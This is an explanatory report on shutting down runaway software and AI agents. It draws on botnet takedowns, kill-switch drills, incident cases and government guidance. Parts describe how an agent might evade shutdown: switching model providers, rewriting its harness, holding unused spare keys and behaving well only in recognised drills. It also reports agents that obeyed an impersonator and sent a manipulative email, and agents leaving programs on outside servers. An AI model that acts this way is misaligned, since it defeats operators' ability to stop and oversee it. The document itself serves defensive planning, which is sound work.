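Suppose the registry has 900 tasks, the second list has 800, and 720 tasks are on both. The registry therefore contains 720 of the 800 tasks on the second list, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all tasks, the total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ tasks with m in common, the estimate is

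N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different tasks, so about 20 tasks are on neither list. If the lists are independent, the usual formula gives a margin of error of roughly ten tasks.

The lists are independent if being on one makes a task neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This condition often fails, because whatever hides a task from one list may also hide it from the other. A script that an agent saved on a contractor's laptop, using a copied API key, might appear in neither the registry nor the issuer's records of new credentials. If there were 220 such tasks, the true total would be 1,200, but the lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 1,000.

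The formula can also overestimate the total. If one list mostly covers continuous services and the other mostly covers scheduled jobs, they will share few tasks even if together they contain nearly everything. With only 400 tasks in common, the formula would give an estimate of 1,800.

The lists should therefore come from systems that fail for different reasons. Registry entries, network traffic and bills from model providers are a better combination than two exports from the same scheduler. A third list helps the operator check whether the first two tend to miss the same tasks. The estimate can't identify the 20 missing tasks, but it gives the operator a reason to keep searching once every listed task has stopped.

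## The field record of stopping self-propagating malware

Defenders have been trying to stop malware (harmful software that runs on other people's machines without their consent) for decades. Their work is the longest record of stopping software on machines that no single party owns. A registry covers work on systems the operator controls, but malware defenders have no registry and usually no right to touch the machines.

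A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. A botnet is a group of infected machines, or bots, controlled by whoever infected them. Bots usually get their commands by contacting a control server, often through a domain name. If defenders obtain the domain, they can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. The bots then connect to the sinkhole, which records the internet address each connection comes from. The attackers can no longer send commands through that domain, but the malware stays on the machines.

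### WannaCry's accidental off switch

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It began spreading at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, obtained a copy more than five hours later. He saw that the worm tried to contact an unregistered domain, so he registered it, as he often did to track botnets.

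MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains why this worked. The worm tried to connect to the domain before encrypting anything, and exited if the connection succeeded. Hutchins thinks its developers wanted to detect the isolated systems researchers use to study malware, some of which respond to requests for any domain, even one that doesn't exist.

Hutchins didn't know any of this when he registered the domain. An employee who read the code told him that the registration had triggered the encryption, so he tested the claim by running the worm twice. The worm did nothing when it could reach the domain and encrypted his test machine when it couldn't.

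According to TechCentral, Hutchins saw 5,000 or 6,000 systems connect at first and 200,000 within an hour. Kryptos Logic, the company behind the sinkhole, estimated that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the domain was registered and reached another two to three million afterwards without encrypting them.

WannaCry's check worked like a lease in reverse, because the worm stopped only while it could reach the sinkhole. The sinkhole therefore had to stay online indefinitely, and its servers came close to their maximum load on the first afternoon. Companies normally block domains linked to malware, but blocking this one would have exposed their computers to encryption. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised administrators to keep the domain reachable or set up a substitute inside their network.

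The registration also stopped only copies that used that domain. By 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) had reported an altered version that used a different domain, which Check Point also registered. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) found the worm still spreading six months later. By then, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million prevented attacks.

### Conficker's 50,000 domains a day

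Conficker was a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008. Every day, all infected machines used a formula to generate the same list of 250 domains and tried each one for new instructions. The attacker could reach them by registering any one of those domains, so defenders had to block all 250.

Researchers soon worked out the formula and could predict future lists. In February 2009, Microsoft, several domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed a working group to register the domains first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that when the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every domain for the next ten days.

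ICANN waived its fees, and most registrars charged nothing. In an earlier case, in late 2008, the security company FireEye registered domains to keep the owners of the Srizbi spam botnet from controlling it. FireEye could afford to do this for only about two weeks, and then the owners regained control.

A new version of Conficker appeared four days after the group's announcement, and another within weeks. The later one generated 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or a country code). Even at $5 each, registering them all would have cost over $90 million a year. The group had less than three weeks to get help from registries in more than 100 countries. Most agreed, though a few said their national rules didn't allow it.

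Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains, so an attacker who held one missed domain would reach about 1% of machines in a day. With 100 such domains, the attacker would reach about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But infected machines could now also pass updates directly to each other, so reaching a few might have been enough to spread an update.

A single missed domain from the old list could reach every machine still using that list. On 10 and 17 March, the working group failed to register two such domains through human error, and some machines upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all, some of them before the errors.

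The defenders could respond when infected machines connected to them, but couldn't order the machines to delete the worm, because Conficker's author had used encryption to block instructions from anyone else. The worm also disabled Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, which made it harder for owners to remove. The working group considered cleanup its biggest failure.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how slowly cleanup went. They used sinkhole records from 62 countries between 2009 and 2014. The attackers had abandoned Conficker years earlier, but nearly a million machines were still infected. After the peak, the number of infections in each country fell roughly as

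bots(t) = H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means a fall of 37% a year. At that rate, infections take about 18 months to halve and almost ten years to fall by 99%.

Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify the owners of infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections with the Conficker worm fell faster in those countries. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so its victims were probably slower than most people to replace their computers.

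### Why addresses aren't machines

A sinkhole records IP addresses, so its count can be higher or lower than the number of infected machines. A thousand home computers could appear as 7,000 addresses in a week if their provider changes their addresses every day, while a thousand office computers that share a connection could appear as one. Sinkholes for Conficker recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, but estimates of infected machines at the peak ranged from about five million to 15 million.

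Asghari and colleagues reduced the double counting by using the average number of different addresses per hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but still measures a trend if the share of missed machines stays about the same. They left out India because so many customers there shared addresses.

WannaCry's address counts were probably too low. Graham Cluley's *Windows XP ‘did not contribute much’ to WannaCry infection totals* quotes both a count of 727,000 addresses over two weeks and Kryptos Logic's estimate of millions of affected systems. The live count on the public graph was too high because, according to MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), it included thousands of people who clicked on links to the domain after it appeared in the news.

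### GameOver Zeus and TrickBot

Criminals used GameOver Zeus to steal more than $100 million. Its bots passed instructions to each other, so defenders couldn't stop it by seizing a central server. It also had a list of generated domains as a fallback. In late May 2014, police and security companies in several countries began acting against both channels. US courts authorised them to redirect the infected machines' traffic to a substitute server, and police pointed the fallback domains at a sinkhole.

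By July, the US Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server. CRN's *DOJ* reports 200,407 infected systems in June and 137,863 on 7 July, a fall of 31% in about a month. At Conficker's median rate, the same fall would have taken more than nine months. The first month was probably the easiest, though, because publicity was at its height and the most attentive owners would have responded first.

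Krebs on Security (2014) reported an attempt to revive the GameOver Zeus botnet on 10 July. The new version had no peer-to-peer links. When Dell SecureWorks took over one of its domains, only 177 infected systems made contact in the next twelve hours. The attackers seem to have started almost from scratch, which suggests that the operation had cut them off from most of their old machines. At the end of 2014, a GameOver Zeus sinkhole recorded nearly 1.9 million addresses over six weeks. An address count over such a long period can't be compared with the July figure, so it doesn't show that the botnet had grown.

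TrickBot, a botnet that delivered other malware, relied mainly on ordinary control servers. Microsoft began legal action against it in October 2020, and hosting companies disabled the servers Microsoft identified. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that 120 of the 128 known servers were down by 18 October. The operators tried to add 59 servers during the operation, and Microsoft disabled all but one. TechTarget quotes Microsoft as saying it found and disabled new servers in under three hours. Seven of the original servers were infected internet-connected devices of the kind people have at home, and these took longer to disable.

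Microsoft's operation against TrickBot disabled 94% of the known servers, but SecurityWeek reported that it had isolated only a relatively small percentage of the bots. A bot presumably needs only one working server to receive a new list of the others. By 20 October the newest servers couldn't respond to bots, so the operation was having some effect. But the malware was still on the infected machines and its operators were still free, and TrickBot recovered. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, had judged that significantly disrupting TrickBot would probably require removing the malware from infected machines on a large scale, as well as acting against the servers and the people running them.

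### Removing Emotet and PlugX

In January 2021, police in several countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, another botnet that installed malware for criminals. Infected computers regularly downloaded updates from these servers. According to the US Department of Justice, police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which the computers then downloaded as an update. The file cut off contact with Emotet's operators immediately. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the file was set to uninstall Emotet at 13:00 on 25 April, by each computer's own clock.

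The Justice Department counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number in the cleanup at about one million. The numbers may differ partly because some computers were no longer infected by January. Neither number measures how many uninstalls succeeded. Jérôme Segura of the security company Malwarebytes told Duo that police could count the computers that downloaded the uninstaller, but that it may not have run on all of them.

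Removing Emotet didn't remove other malware it had already installed, which could include TrickBot. Emotet returned in November 2021, at first through machines that still had TrickBot.

PlugX, which US authorities attribute to hackers backed by the Chinese government, spread through USB devices. Courthouse News reports that the French company Sekoia found PlugX's control server in September 2023 and that French police controlled it by July 2024. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the police and the FBI could send from the server. The FBI first tested the command to check that it didn't affect anything else on the computers.

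The FBI needed court permission to delete the PlugX malware from other people's computers. It obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Department of Justice reports that the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, and that the FBI was notifying their owners through internet providers. The warrants didn't cover computers in other countries, and the deletion command couldn't reach a copy on an unplugged USB drive.

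### What made the difference

| Malware | What defenders had to control | Did the attackers regain contact with infected machines? | Did defenders delete the malware remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | One domain | No, but altered copies appeared | No |
| Conficker | 250, then 50,000 domains a day | Yes, through missed domains | No |
| GameOver Zeus | Links between bots, and fallback domains | Apparently with few, if any | No |
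| TrickBot | At least 128 servers | Yes | No |
| Emotet | Its update servers | No sign of it, but new infections followed | Yes |
| PlugX | One control server | No sign of it | Yes, in the US under warrants |

Malware that depended on a central server or domain was much easier to stop, but only if the attackers couldn't replace that server or domain for machines they had already infected. TrickBot's operators kept adding servers, whereas WannaCry's developers could change the domain only in new copies.

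Defenders also did better when they acted at once on every route that carried instructions to the bots. If they had blocked only GameOver Zeus's fallback domains, the bots could have kept passing instructions to each other. Secrecy probably helped too. Conficker's author released a new version four days after the working group's announcement, while The Record reports that US authorities delayed disclosing the PlugX operation until January 2025.

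Legal authority mattered most for removal. Registering an unused domain doesn't require a warrant, but deleting files from someone else's computer generally requires permission from a court or the owner. Removal also requires a technical way to do it. Police could use Emotet's update system and PlugX's delete command, but Conficker accepted instructions only from its author.

Defenders who disconnect infected machines without cleaning them have to keep the sinkhole running for years, and other attackers can infect the same machines. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole's records also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole's records, or 6% when they compared one day at a time.

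### Hosted and self-run AI models

An AI agent that uses a model hosted on a provider's computers has to contact the provider whenever it needs to plan a step. The provider can refuse these requests, as OpenAI's Control Room does for research jobs. This gives defenders a better point of control than they had with most botnets. Conficker kept spreading after defenders cut it off, because each machine already had all the code it needed. An agent without its model has only the programs and instructions it has already produced.

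Unlike a sinkhole operator, the provider already runs the servers that answer the agent, and it can count requests by account instead of guessing from addresses. But an agent with keys for several providers could switch when one refused it, much as a Conficker machine tried the next domain on its list. The providers would then have to share what they knew about the agent and cut it off at about the same time.

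Cutting off an agent's model doesn't remove programs the agent has left on other people's machines, such as those OpenAI's agents placed on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. As with a botnet, someone with access to the machines has to find and delete the programs.

An agent that runs a model from openly released weights on a machine it controls doesn't need a provider, so it makes no model calls that a sinkhole could answer. The model's developer can take down the download page, but this doesn't affect copies that people or agents have already made.

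Hardware still limits where such an agent can run. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters need about 140 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 35 GB when compressed to half a byte. Most of the computers that WannaCry infected could not have run it. A large self-run model would therefore probably need rented or stolen servers, so cloud companies and the owners of those servers would have a chance to shut it down. Smaller models can run on far more computers but are usually less capable.

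An agent that uses a hosted model can replicate by copying its harness, instructions and keys to another machine, but every copy still depends on the provider. An agent that runs its own model also has to copy the weights and find suitable hardware. Researchers usually test self-replication on machines they have prepared, so a successful copy shows that a model can carry out the steps, but not that its copies could survive a coordinated attempt to remove them.

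People made all the changes that kept these botnets going, and Conficker's author took days or weeks to release each new version. A capable agent might be able to rewrite its own code faster, leaving defenders less time to use a point of control before they lose it. An operator can prepare by building a signed stop-and-delete command into the harness before deployment. The harness should also stop when it loses contact, whereas WannaCry kept spreading if its check got no response. Neither measure would work on a copy whose harness the agent had rewritten, and if that copy also ran its own model, there might be no API calls for defenders to count.

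## Drills and fault injection as tests of the shutdown path

The FBI tested PlugX's delete command before sending it to thousands of computers. Operators of AI agents can test their own stop commands much more easily, since they control most of the machines involved, but they have to keep testing. If an agent that pays suppliers breaks, someone notices within a day or so, but its emergency stop may go unused for years. In that time the company adds servers that the stop script doesn't list, the script's credential expires, and the engineer who knew the procedure takes another job. These faults have no visible effect until someone needs to stop the agent.

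### How often to test

Safety engineers have the same problem with equipment such as emergency valves, which sit idle until an accident. They estimate the average probability that the equipment will fail when someone needs it as

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where PFD stands for "probability of failure on demand", λ is the rate of failures that nobody notices, and T is the time between tests. The chance that the equipment is already broken is close to zero just after a successful test and rises to about λT just before the next one, so the average is half of λT.

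Suppose a stop path develops one unnoticed failure per 100,000 hours. With yearly tests, the test interval T is 8,760 hours, and the probability that the path is broken when needed is 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.4%.

The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that λT is small. It also assumes that every test finds any fault present, that someone repairs the fault immediately, and that emergencies are independent of whether the stop path is working.

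Tests that miss some faults can be much less effective. If monthly tests find 90% of faults and the other 10% stay hidden for ten years, the hidden faults alone add an average of 4.4% over that period. The total is about 4.7%, slightly worse than with a yearly test that finds every fault.

A constant hourly failure rate is also a poor fit for software, which mostly breaks when someone changes it. If each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the stop path, and the company makes 20 releases a week, monthly tests leave an average probability of about 4% that the path is broken. It would be better to run a short automated test after every release and the full drill once a month.

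Nobody knows λ for a new system, and successful drills narrow the estimate slowly. Twelve passes in a row rule out only failure probabilities above about 22%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above 4.4% takes 67 passes in a row, even if the system never changes.

### Knight Capital's untested stop

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a stop function it hadn't retested since 2005 failed, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

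Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg relied on a function that counted the shares traded and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled.

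In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server started running Power Peg and received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

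Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

A drill might not have exposed the fault in Power Peg, because nobody intended to use that code again. But if staff had been required to disconnect the router during a drill, they would have discovered that they had no procedure for doing so. Disconnecting it would have limited the loss even before anyone found the cause.

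### Recovery tools that needed the failed network

A fault that causes an emergency can also disable the tools for dealing with it. On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command disconnected Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres. Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started* reports that a bug in an audit tool let the command through.

Engineers couldn't reach Facebook's data centres in the usual way because the network was down. In an account quoted in a 2021 message on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, Facebook also said that losing the domain name system broke many of the internal tools for investigating outages. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, didn't work either. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* reports that staff had to carry out the recovery on site, and ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook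 went down so badly last week* puts the outage at almost six hours.

In its "storm" drills, Facebook took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook (2021) credits these drills with helping engineers bring services back without further failures, but none had simulated the loss of the backbone.

These were recovery tools, but a stop command can have the same weakness. Suppose the accounts-payable operator must log in through the company's identity service, and a faulty agent is flooding that service with requests. The operator may be unable to log in and stop the agent. A drill can test for this by blocking the identity service before the operator tries to stop the agent.

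### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a running system to see whether it can handle them. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down individual servers. Google's disaster recovery tests use a similar approach for larger failures and also test how staff respond.

*Chaos Engineering* (2017), by engineers at Netflix, treats each exercise as an experiment. The team chooses a measure of normal behavior visible from outside the system, then predicts how a fault will affect it. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes Netflix's version, in which the measure is the number of videos customers start per second. The hypothesis is that losing one server won't change this number. Chaos Monkey shuts the server down, and if the number changes, developers have a fault to fix.

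Netflix runs these experiments on the live system because a test copy may differ from it. The team therefore has to limit the harm an experiment can do, called its "blast radius". *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) lists limiting the blast radius among the five principles of chaos engineering.

For a shutdown, the hypothesis is that one run's effects will stop by a deadline while everything else continues. The accounts-payable team should measure this in the bank's records, since an agent's own log could omit a payment. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, includes advice to involve everyone who works on the system in writing the hypothesis. This would help here because the person who runs the scheduler may know about a job the payments team has forgotten.

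### A stand-down drill for the accounts-payable deployment

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations run "stand-down drills" before they give agents access to any system. The drill checks that, after an order to stop, agents have ceased all activity and can no longer reach systems. The article recommends testing agents together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

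Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* outlines a similar drill for broadband companies. An employee gives an agent several harmless simulated tasks, withdraws its permission halfway through, and independently checks queued actions, credentials, child tasks and logs. Both articles are opinion pieces and report no results, but the idea is easy to turn into a test.

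Suppose the accounts-payable company now gives its agents 60-second leases, and its payment worker checks each payment's authority right before contacting the bank. The drill team starts a run that can only pay $1 invoices to an account the company owns. At 10:05, an operator who didn't help plan the drill gives the order to stop.

| Part | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Three subagents are handling test invoices | By 10:06, no reachable machine lists a process from the run, and none comes back by 11:00 |
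| Tokens | The team keeps copies of the access token and the credential that renews it | At 10:06, the payment service refuses the token and the issuer refuses to renew it |
| Queue | A test payment is due at 10:20, next to an unrelated real one | The bank receives only the unrelated payment |
| Schedule | A copy of the nightly job is due at 10:30 | No new run starts |
| Unreachable machine | At 10:05, a firewall rule cuts the payer's machine off from the control plane but not from the payment service | The payer stops by 10:06:01 and stays stopped when the link returns at 10:40, and the control panel doesn't list it as stopped before its lease has lapsed |

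The payment service must refuse the copied token even if every subagent has already stopped. Otherwise a working lease could hide a broken token check, leaving the company with one layer of protection when it thinks it has two. If the service uses self-contained tokens, it will fail this test until the token expires, so the company should decide before the drill whether to change how the service checks tokens or accept a later deadline.

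The team also needs evidence that the payments would have gone out without the stop. It can let one test payment reach the bank at 10:00. If that payment never arrives, the absence of later payments doesn't show that the stop worked.

The team has to read the payer's state from the unreachable machine's own console, because the control plane can't access it. The supplier's agent needs a separate drill with the supplier's cooperation.

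Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that defence organisations should also show that they can keep essential functions running without the AI. A shutdown drill could test this by having a member of the finance team pay an urgent invoice by hand while the agents are stopped. If nobody can, an operator may hesitate to shut the agents down in a real emergency.

Drills can cause accidents. In October 2011, ten months before its larger loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. The accounts-payable team should therefore cap what the test run can spend and name someone who can end the drill early. The drill should count as finished only when the team has removed the test invoices, copied tokens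 and firewall rule.

### Government guidance on shutdown and restart

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend building ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", testing controls with both people and AI systems before using them, and running drills. They don't define "rapidly" or specify how often to run drills, so a company could follow these recommendations and still have a shutdown process that is slow or rarely tested.

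The Vanguard USA reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have broken or been tampered with. Stopping when a monitor fails works like a dead-man switch. It removes an agent's incentive to disable its monitor in order to keep working, but as with any fail-closed design, a fault in the monitor also stops agents that are working properly.

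National Law Review summarises what a company should do after an incident. It should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents accessed. Before restarting, it should rebuild from versions it has verified, confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. OpenAI's evaluations in July would have been a good case for these checks, since agents were back on the internet a day after the evaluations resumed.

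Replaying an incident tests the new controls against the agents' old actions, but the agents may act differently next time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop said investigators struggle to reproduce incidents because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. A company should probably replay the recorded actions and also let fresh agents attempt the same task under close supervision.

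In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company objects that the monitoring recommended in the practices covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out identities and API tokens. A team that checked only those four layers during a stand-down drill could miss a token that still works. The practices do recommend revoking credentials, so the gap is in checking that revocation worked.

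Australia's cyber security agency published similar guidance in November. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It doesn't cover agents in production, and the US practices apply mainly to training and evaluation, so a company that uses agents to pay its suppliers has to adapt both.

### Restarting can cause a second incident

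A paused system may accumulate work that is out of date by the time it restarts. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI had about 30 minutes of raised error rates across several models for this reason (OpenAI, 2026). A circuit breaker, a safeguard that halts operations when something looks wrong, had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. Meanwhile, other automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many of the programs that run the models out of service. Engineers had to reassign the capacity by hand. OpenAI said it would add safeguards to keep queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause.

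The pause worked in this incident, and no agent misbehaved. The same thing could easily happen in the accounts-payable deployment. If an operator pauses the payment worker for an hour and other programs submit a payment every 20 seconds, 180 payments will be waiting when it resumes. Some may be duplicates from the faulty run, and the finance team may have paid others by hand.

A safer restart would discard payments that relied on the withdrawn authority, compare the rest with the bank's records, and release them in small batches. The drill should therefore continue through the restart. The team could pay one queued test invoice by hand during the stop, then check after the restart that the payment worker doesn't pay it again.

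### Agents that recognise a drill

An agent may be able to tell a drill from real work, for example if every drill starts at 10:00 on the first Monday of the month and involves $1 invoices. It could then stop promptly during drills and behave differently in an emergency, so a good record in drills is weak evidence that the agent is willing to stop.

Drills provide better evidence about controls that don't need the agent's cooperation. A payment service that rejects revoked tokens will do so whether or not the agent knows a drill is under way. But the drill tests only the routes the agent uses. An agent that had copied a second API key could leave it unused during the drill, and the team would not test whether that key still worked.

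Unannounced drills during ordinary work are harder for the agent to recognise, but they put real payments at risk. The team can also replace the agent with a person or a purpose-built program that has the same permissions and tries everything it can to keep working after the stop. This avoids the problem of an agent that behaves well only when tested, but the substitute may not try everything the agent would.

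## Cases of shutdown controls being attacked or misused

Anyone who manages to send a working stop command can trigger a shutdown, and the more of a deployment the command reaches, the more damage its misuse can do. Outside attackers, insiders, manufacturers and governments have all used such controls to disable things that other people depended on. Most of the known cases involve modems, laptops and vehicles, but the controls resemble those that companies are building for AI agents.

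### Attacks from outside

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker broke into the network that managed home satellite modems for Viasat, a US broadband company. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and tens of thousands went offline. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

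A factory reset could restore the modems, but they were in customers' homes, and Viasat mostly sold through distributors. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, records that governments attributed the attack to Russia, which denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

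On 11 March 2026, attackers remotely wiped employees' devices at Stryker, a US maker of medical technology. They reportedly used Microsoft Intune, a tool that lets a company's IT staff configure or erase its computers and phones. It is unclear how many devices they wiped:

- Handala, a pro-Iranian group that took credit, claimed more than 200,000 systems, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*.
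- The news site BleepingComputer had an unnamed source who put the number at nearly 80,000 in three hours, according to SOCRadar, a security company.
- Stryker's public updates give no number.

The lower figure seems more likely, since the attackers had a reason to exaggerate, but it depends on one anonymous source. Early reports said the attack involved no malware, as did Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first, but on 23 March the company announced that investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers had used to hide their activity.

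The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals had to reschedule some procedures that used implants made for individual patients. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reports that many employees couldn't work and went home. Stryker took about a month to fully restore its operations, Whooley reported on 10 April in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026). Its sales that quarter grew by 2.6%, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year, according to MedTech Dive.

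An attacker can also sabotage a stop control so that it fails in an emergency. *The Law of Stop* describes Triton, malware built to reprogram the controllers that bring an industrial plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Investigators found it in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Agents that obey strangers

*The Law of Stop* also cites evidence from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) that some AI agents obey a stop request without checking who sent it. Researchers in that study tried to manipulate agents on the chat service Discord, and one changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to help.

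The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name and followed instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give the researcher administrative access.

In another test, a researcher persuaded the same agent to follow rules in a document the researcher could edit. The researcher added a "security test day" on which the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and the agent sent one of them a manipulative email.

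These are individual cases, so they don't show how often agents would obey a stranger. Several researchers tried the false name and failed before one succeeded. But the cases do show that an agent's willingness to stop can be a weakness if the agent also decides whose orders to follow. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such numbers. It would be safer for the harness to verify stop commands before the model sees them.

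### Insiders, manufacturers and governments

Insiders may already have the access that outside attackers would need to steal. In 2010, a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, misused the dealer's system for immobilising the cars of customers who fell behind on their payments. He disabled cars or set off their horns, affecting more than 100 drivers. The dealer had closed his account when it laid him off, but he logged in with a colleague's password.

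Manufacturers can disable products that customers have already paid for. Nest, a home technology company owned by Google's parent, bought the maker of Revolv, a $300 home automation hub, and closed the service behind it in May 2016, so the hubs stopped working. Nest didn't need to send a stop command because the hubs depended on its servers, much as an agent depends on a lease.

Remote locks can also protect owners. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked it remotely. The same lock would work against a farmer in a dispute with the manufacturer. For AI built into office software, IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should control the switch. A customer whose agents pay salaries would want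 some notice before the vendor used it.

Governments can order companies to use shutdown controls that the companies would not have used on their own. In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered internet and mobile providers to cut their services. Most of the country was offline for about five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million. The order also cut off hospitals, banks and people who had nothing to do with the protests.

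A government may also shut down more than it intends to. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing national security. According to *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company disputed the reasons for the order, and full access didn't return until 1 July. The order was a contested safety measure, not an attack on opponents, but a control that could distinguish between users would have caused much less disruption.

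### Proving that a stop command is genuine

A harness can require each stop command to carry a digital signature, which only someone with the operator's secret key can produce. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that attackers can pose as trusted agents when protocols lack strong authentication. But a signature doesn't prevent replay, in which someone copies a genuine command and sends it again later. If the operator stops all payment agents on Monday, an attacker could resend the signed command on Tuesday.

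To prevent this, each command can carry a unique number and an expiry time. Suppose command 58 expires at 16:10. The harness refuses a copy that arrives at 16:08 because it has already carried out number 58, and it refuses a copy that arrives the next day because the command has expired. The harness has to save the numbers to disk so that it doesn't lose them in a restart.

Each of these checks can also block a real stop. The operator may lose the key, or a command may expire before a slow network delivers it. If commands are valid for five minutes, a machine whose clock is six minutes fast will reject all of them. Expiry also conflicts with keeping a stop on record for machines that were offline when it was sent. A command that names a single run can safely stay valid for months, but a command to stop all agents should expire quickly, and leases should stop any machine that misses it.

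Signatures don't help against an attacker who blocks agents from getting permission to keep running instead of sending a stop command. If agents need a new lease every 60 seconds, flooding the leasing service with traffic for a little over a minute could stop all of them. The Viasat attack included a flood of traffic that made it hard for many modems to stay online.

### Approval by two people out of three

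Someone who steals a single account can't misuse a control that needs approval from two people. A week after the Stryker attack, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) recommended requiring a second administrator to approve actions such as wiping devices. It also recommended phishing-resistant logins and giving each administrator only the permissions their job requires.

Suppose a company names three people who can approve a stop. Each has a 1% chance each year of losing control of their account and a 90% chance of answering an alert within five minutes. In one emergency, they answer after 2, 7 and 25 minutes.

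| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough accounts in a year | Chance that enough people answer within five minutes | Time to stop in this emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.97% | 99.9% | 2 minutes |
| Any two | 0.03% | 97.2% | 7 minutes |
| All three | 0.0001% | 72.9% | 25 minutes |

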